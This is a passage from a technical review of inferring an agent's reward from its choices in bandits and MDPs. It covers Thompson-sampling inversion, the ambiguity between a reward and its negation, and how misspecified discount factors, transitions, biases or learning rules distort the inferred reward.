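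A Thompson learner's draw for each arm is its estimate μ_a plus a random part e_a, whose distribution the observer can calculate from the pulls. The observer could therefore look for the estimates that maximize

Σ over arms a of q_a μ_a − E[ max over a of (μ_a + e_a) ]

At the maximum, the predicted probabilities equal the observed ones. This exact method requires the same information about the prior and the noise as Petriconi and colleagues' method, and it removes the error from approximating Thompson sampling. However, it is slow when there are many arms. In one calculation with 10,000 arms, Menet and colleagues' approximation took 30 seconds instead of 21 days. For a handful of arms, the exact method seems better.

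### Experiments with four arms

Petriconi and colleagues simulated learners choosing among four arms with mean rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They set all noise and prior variances to 1 and ran each test 100 times.

The first test used the Ψ learner with batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pulls, over 20,000 rounds. Higher cut-offs made the inversion more stable but left fewer usable rounds, as expected from the theory. Larger batches gave more accurate probabilities.

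The second test used learners that did not follow the Ψ version, over 2,000 rounds with a cut-off of 0.4. One was a Thompson sampler, and another used Maillard sampling, which makes an arm less likely the further its average falls below the best and the more often the learner has pulled it. A third used Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which adds random noise to each average and picks the highest total. The observer knew the exact probabilities and inverted them with Ψ. The errors were largest for Maillard sampling and smallest for Thompson sampling. Inverting with Φ gave visibly smaller errors for the Thompson and Boltzmann–Gumbel learners, which fits Menet and colleagues' finding that Φ is closer to Thompson's probabilities.

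These results make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, Petriconi and colleagues kept only the runs in which ε was below 0.2, which a real observer couldn't do, because calculating ε requires the learner's rewards. Second, the cut-off of 0.4 leaves only rounds in which the learner believes the arms are nearly equal. For a Thompson learner with independent beliefs, the believed gap in such a round is at most a quarter of √(s_a² + s_ref²), so always estimating a gap of zero would also give small errors. Including that estimate as a baseline would have shown how much the inversion adds.

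As the learners settled, the average error in usable rounds levelled off while W kept falling, because few new rounds were usable. The effect was stronger with eight arms, where two arms rarely had a probability of 0.4 each. W became very small, but Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading this as better inversion. When they inverted Maillard sampling with Φ for eight arms, only three of the 100 runs met the condition on ε.

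## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong decision rule

To infer an agent's reward from its choices, the observer has to assume something about how the agent turns its reward into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without any such assumption, even an observer who can predict everything the agent does can infer nothing about the reward.

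### A reward and its opposite

A decision rule can be written as a function p that takes a reward function r and returns a policy π, so π = p(r). The observer knows π exactly and looks for a pair (p, r) that produces it. Such a pair exists for every r, because p can be a rule that ignores the reward and always returns π.

Suppose that a player at the casino always chooses a machine that pays 5 on average over one that pays 3. At least three pairs fit:

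- The player wants money and always picks the best machine for getting it.
- The player wants to lose money and always picks the worst machine for losing it.
- The player doesn't care about money and plays the machine that pays 5 out of habit.

The second pair reverses both the decision rule and the reward of the first. An agent that perfectly maximizes r makes the same choices in every environment as one that perfectly minimizes −r. Observing an optimal agent in more environments removed much of the ambiguity about its reward, but it can't show which of these two pairs is correct.

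Acting on the wrong pair of decision rule and reward function can serve the agent very badly. For any policy someone adopts on the agent's behalf, some reward function fits the agent's behaviour and gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they argue that it doesn't help:

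1. Applying p to r gives π. A program that describes any pair therefore needs only a little extra code to become a program for π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A program for π needs only a little extra code to become "ignore the reward and follow π", together with a reward of zero everywhere. This empty explanation is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, so the true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

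The argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could have a one-character name for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the empty one. A realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. They don't prove the conjecture, but the third step doesn't depend on it, because even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

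### Assumptions that exclude the opposite

The observer therefore needs assumptions that it can't get from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what another person wants and where that person made mistakes.

One option is to assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. This rules out the possibility that the player is trying to lose money and is perfectly bad at it. The methods in earlier sections all make a similar assumption.

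Another option is to learn the decision rule from tasks where the observer already knows the agent's reward, an approach that Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) consider in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The observer can then use that rule to infer the reward in other tasks, provided that the agent uses the same rule in both sets of tasks.

The observer may also know something about how the agent works internally. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he is playing with great confidence. Alice calls the bet, which fits both wanting to win the money and going by the odds, and wanting Bob to win and going by his confidence. If Alice were a program, the observer could check the code to see whether the decision to call depends on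 the cards or on Bob's manner. This works only if the observer knows what each part of the program represents, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

### Which errors are harmless

In practice, an observer's assumed decision rule is usually roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer with unlimited data who fits one decision rule to an agent that follows another. They ask whether the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, or at least has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

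| What the observer gets wrong | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| The noise level λ of a softmax agent | The ranking of policies is still right |
| The form of the noise, when the agent takes the best action most often | The optimal policies are still right, but the ranking of the others may be wrong |
| Assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, when it does | No guarantee |
| The discount factor | Even the optimal policies may be wrong |
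| The transition probabilities | Even the optimal policies may be wrong |

The second row applies if the observer uses the softmax rule from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and the observer's model reproduces the behaviour exactly, which a linear reward with a few features often can't do. It doesn't apply to the entropy-regularized agent, which may often take a suboptimal action.

### A wrong discount factor

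Suppose that a softmax agent with λ = 1 has three choices each evening. It can stay at home, for a reward of 0. It can eat at the café next door, for an immediate reward of 1. Or it can travel to a restaurant, for a reward of 1.25 three steps later. The agent's discount factor is 0.8, so at the moment of choice the restaurant is worth

0.8³ × 1.25 = 0.64

The agent stays at home 18 per cent of the time, goes to the café 48 per cent of the time and goes to the restaurant 34 per cent of the time. From these frequencies the observer correctly works out that the café is worth 1 and the restaurant 0.64. But if the observer believes that the discount factor is 0.9, it calculates the restaurant's reward as

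0.64 / 0.9³ = 0.88

and concludes that the agent likes the café better. If the restaurant opened a branch next door, the observer would recommend the wrong place.

If the observer had assumed 0.81, its estimate would have been 1.20, which is close to the true value. The error stays small because the observer assumes that travelling itself brings no reward. Without a restriction like this, any error in the discount factor, however slight, can produce an inferred reward whose ranking of policies is essentially unrelated to the true reward's ranking, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

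The cause is reward shaping. Suppose that an agent can reach its destination directly or by way of a stop, and that its discount factor is 0.90 but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer can add 0.91x to the reward for going to the stop and subtract x from the reward for going on from there. At a discount factor of 0.91 these changes cancel, so the observer's reward fits the behaviour equally well for every x. At the true discount factor they leave

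0.91x − 0.90x = 0.01x

With x = 1,000, the stop looks better by 10 than it should, and with x = −1,000 it looks worse by 10.

This is a worst case, because an observer who prefers small rewards wouldn't choose x = 1,000, and an observer whose features can't form a shaping bonus would be unable to choose it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but then the true reward has to satisfy the restriction too.

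### Wrong transition probabilities

Their example for transition probabilities is a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. Its average reward is 1 if all three moves earn 1, or if the straight move earns −1 and each diagonal move earns 2. If moves to the left earn the opposite rewards, an agent with either reward function keeps trying to go right.

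An observer who thinks the grid is dry, so that every move goes straight, infers that the agent likes moving right. If the agent has the second reward function, the opposite is true, because it would go left on a dry grid. The rewards in this example depend on where the agent lands as well as on the move it attempts.

Skalse and Abate also prove that for a softmax agent, tiny errors in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. This happens when the agent is almost indifferent, because its choices are then close to random whether it slightly likes or slightly dislikes something. Their measure of error does not depend on the scale of the reward, so reversing even a faint preference counts as a complete failure, although the agent would lose very little by it.

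### A known bias can help the observer

A bias isn't necessarily a problem if the observer knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from optimal choice, including softmax noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each bias changes one part of the Bellman equation. An optimistic agent, for example, plans as if good outcomes were more likely than they are.

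In 20 random MDPs with ten states each, the observer had to identify the agent's reward from 64 candidates. When the observer knew the agent's bias and saw 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases had some strength at which the agent's reward was easier to infer than an optimal agent's. Many of them made it harder to infer at other strengths.

Agents that plan fewer steps ahead can reveal more about their reward because their behaviour varies more with θ, as it did for the softmax agents earlier. In a driving simulation, the observer had to tell apart four rewards that put different weights on speed and other goals. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward it had. A car that planned only three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed. The observer's average log score corresponds to a probability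 of 50 per cent on the true reward when the car planned three steps ahead, 44 per cent for five steps and 25 per cent for seven, which is no better than guessing.

The observer benefits from an agent's bias only if it knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased agents as softmax agents, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. An observer that assumes a softmax agent then concludes that the nearby reward is about as large as the distant one, or larger.

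But a roughly correct model was often enough. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed softmax noise. So did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a limited number of steps ahead and having a low discount factor. All of these agents were simulated, because scoring the estimates requires knowing the true rewards, and nobody knows those for real people.

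### Learning the bias

An observer that doesn't know the agent's bias could try to learn it. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. In one version, the network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the observer then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, the observer knew no rewards. The network started as an imitation of an optimal agent, and the observer then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

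The tasks were 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or penalized squares. The table shows the reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. In the first column, the observer used an exact planning calculation and assumed the agent was close to optimal.

| Agent | Exact planner | Network, some rewards known | Network, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
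| Optimal | 98.1 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Softmax | 8.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Softmax and overconfident | 8.7 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 agents | 71.9 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. This is true for the agents without noise, where an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption did better. But the exact planner failed badly with several noisy agents, so learning did better on average. An exact planner that allowed for softmax noise would have been a fairer comparison, and it might have beaten both networks.

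When the observer knew no rewards and the network didn't start out imitating an optimal agent, the average score fell to 2.6 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts such a failure, because without assuming rationality the observer has no reason to prefer the true reward to its opposite.

### Exploration that looks like preference

In a bandit, the discount factor and the transition probabilities no longer matter, and Skalse and Abate's result about discounting explicitly excludes this case. The observer still can't distinguish a learner that seeks rewards from one that avoids the negatives of those rewards, because both make the same choices. The observer can also be wrong about how the agent learns.

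Take the player from the opening section, whose machine A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and whose machine B has averaged 0.4 over 25. Their UCB bonuses are 0.37 and 0.74. Suppose that the player makes softmax choices based on the total scores, with λ = 0.1, and doesn't update them for a while. An observer who takes the player for a settled softmax agent calculates the difference in payout as

λ log [ π(B)/π(A) ] = (0.4 − 0.6) + (0.74 − 0.37) = 0.17

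The player picks B 85 per cent of the time, so the observer infers that B pays 0.17 more than A, but the player estimates that B pays 0.2 less. The 0.37 error equals the difference between the two machines' bonuses, and the bonus is always larger for the machine with fewer pulls. For the same reason, the observer's θ in a contextual bandit tends to put too much weight on features that the learner has rarely tried.

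A long log can produce the opposite error. Consider a standard UCB learner with two arms, one of which pays 0.2 less than the other. Over 10,000 rounds it pulls the worse arm about 300 times. An observer who treats these as softmax choices with λ = 0.1 estimates the gap as

0.1 × log(9,700/300) = 0.35

Over a million rounds, the learner pulls the worse arm only about 660 times, and the estimate rises to 0.73. The observer's error grows with more data because the learner pulls the worse arm less and less often while the gap stays the same.

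Knowing that the agent is learning isn't enough, because Guo and colleagues' two formulas give very different gaps for the same number of pulls.

The observer may also be wrong about which options the agent considered, as with the randomly chosen patients in the transplant study. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

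### Choosing among learning rules

An observer with several candidate learning rules can test which one best explains the choices. Aubert, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits*, do this for psychology experiments, where the experimenter sets the rewards, and so knows them, but doesn't know how the person learns.

Their first method fits every candidate rule to the early choices, then picks the rule that gives the highest probability to the later ones. Such a test is routine for independent data, but a learner's choices depend on one another and its behaviour keeps changing. Aubert and colleagues prove that the method still works. If there are M candidates and L later choices, then on average

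error of the chosen rule ≤ C × error of the best candidate + c × (log L + log M)/L

Here C can be any constant above 1, and c depends on C. The errors measure how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the actual ones, using a slightly different standard measure on each side. With 250 later choices and six candidates, the last fraction is 0.029. With 600 candidates, it rises only to 0.048.

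The second method fits and compares the rules on the same choices, and it penalizes rules with more parameters. Its guarantee holds only while the learner still has a reasonable chance of picking each option. Once the learner stops making mistakes, its later choices add no information about how it learned.

Aubert and colleagues tested both methods on a task in which people sort nine objects into two categories and are told after each choice whether they were right. The objects differ in colour, size, pattern and shape. Six candidate rules differ in which objects the learner treats as alike, ranging from a rule that treats all nine alike to one that memorizes each object individually.

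With 500 simulated choices, both methods correctly identified five of the six rules in more than 65 per cent of runs. The sixth, learning by heart, was harder to detect because it has the most parameters, and only the second method identified it in more than 60 per cent of runs.

They then applied the methods to 176 people who had needed at least 100 trials. The second method classified about 70 per cent of them as learning by heart. Some of these classifications are probably wrong, because in the simulations this method also tended to select learning by heart when another rule was true.

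Neither method estimates θ, but an observer could use one to identify a person's learning rule in a task with known rewards, then assume that rule when inferring θ in another task. As with Shah and colleagues' planners, this requires the person to learn the same way in both tasks. The error bound covers only how well a rule predicts choices, so it would not guarantee a good estimate of θ. In the transplant simulations, models that predicted choices almost equally well differed considerably in how accurately they recovered beliefs.
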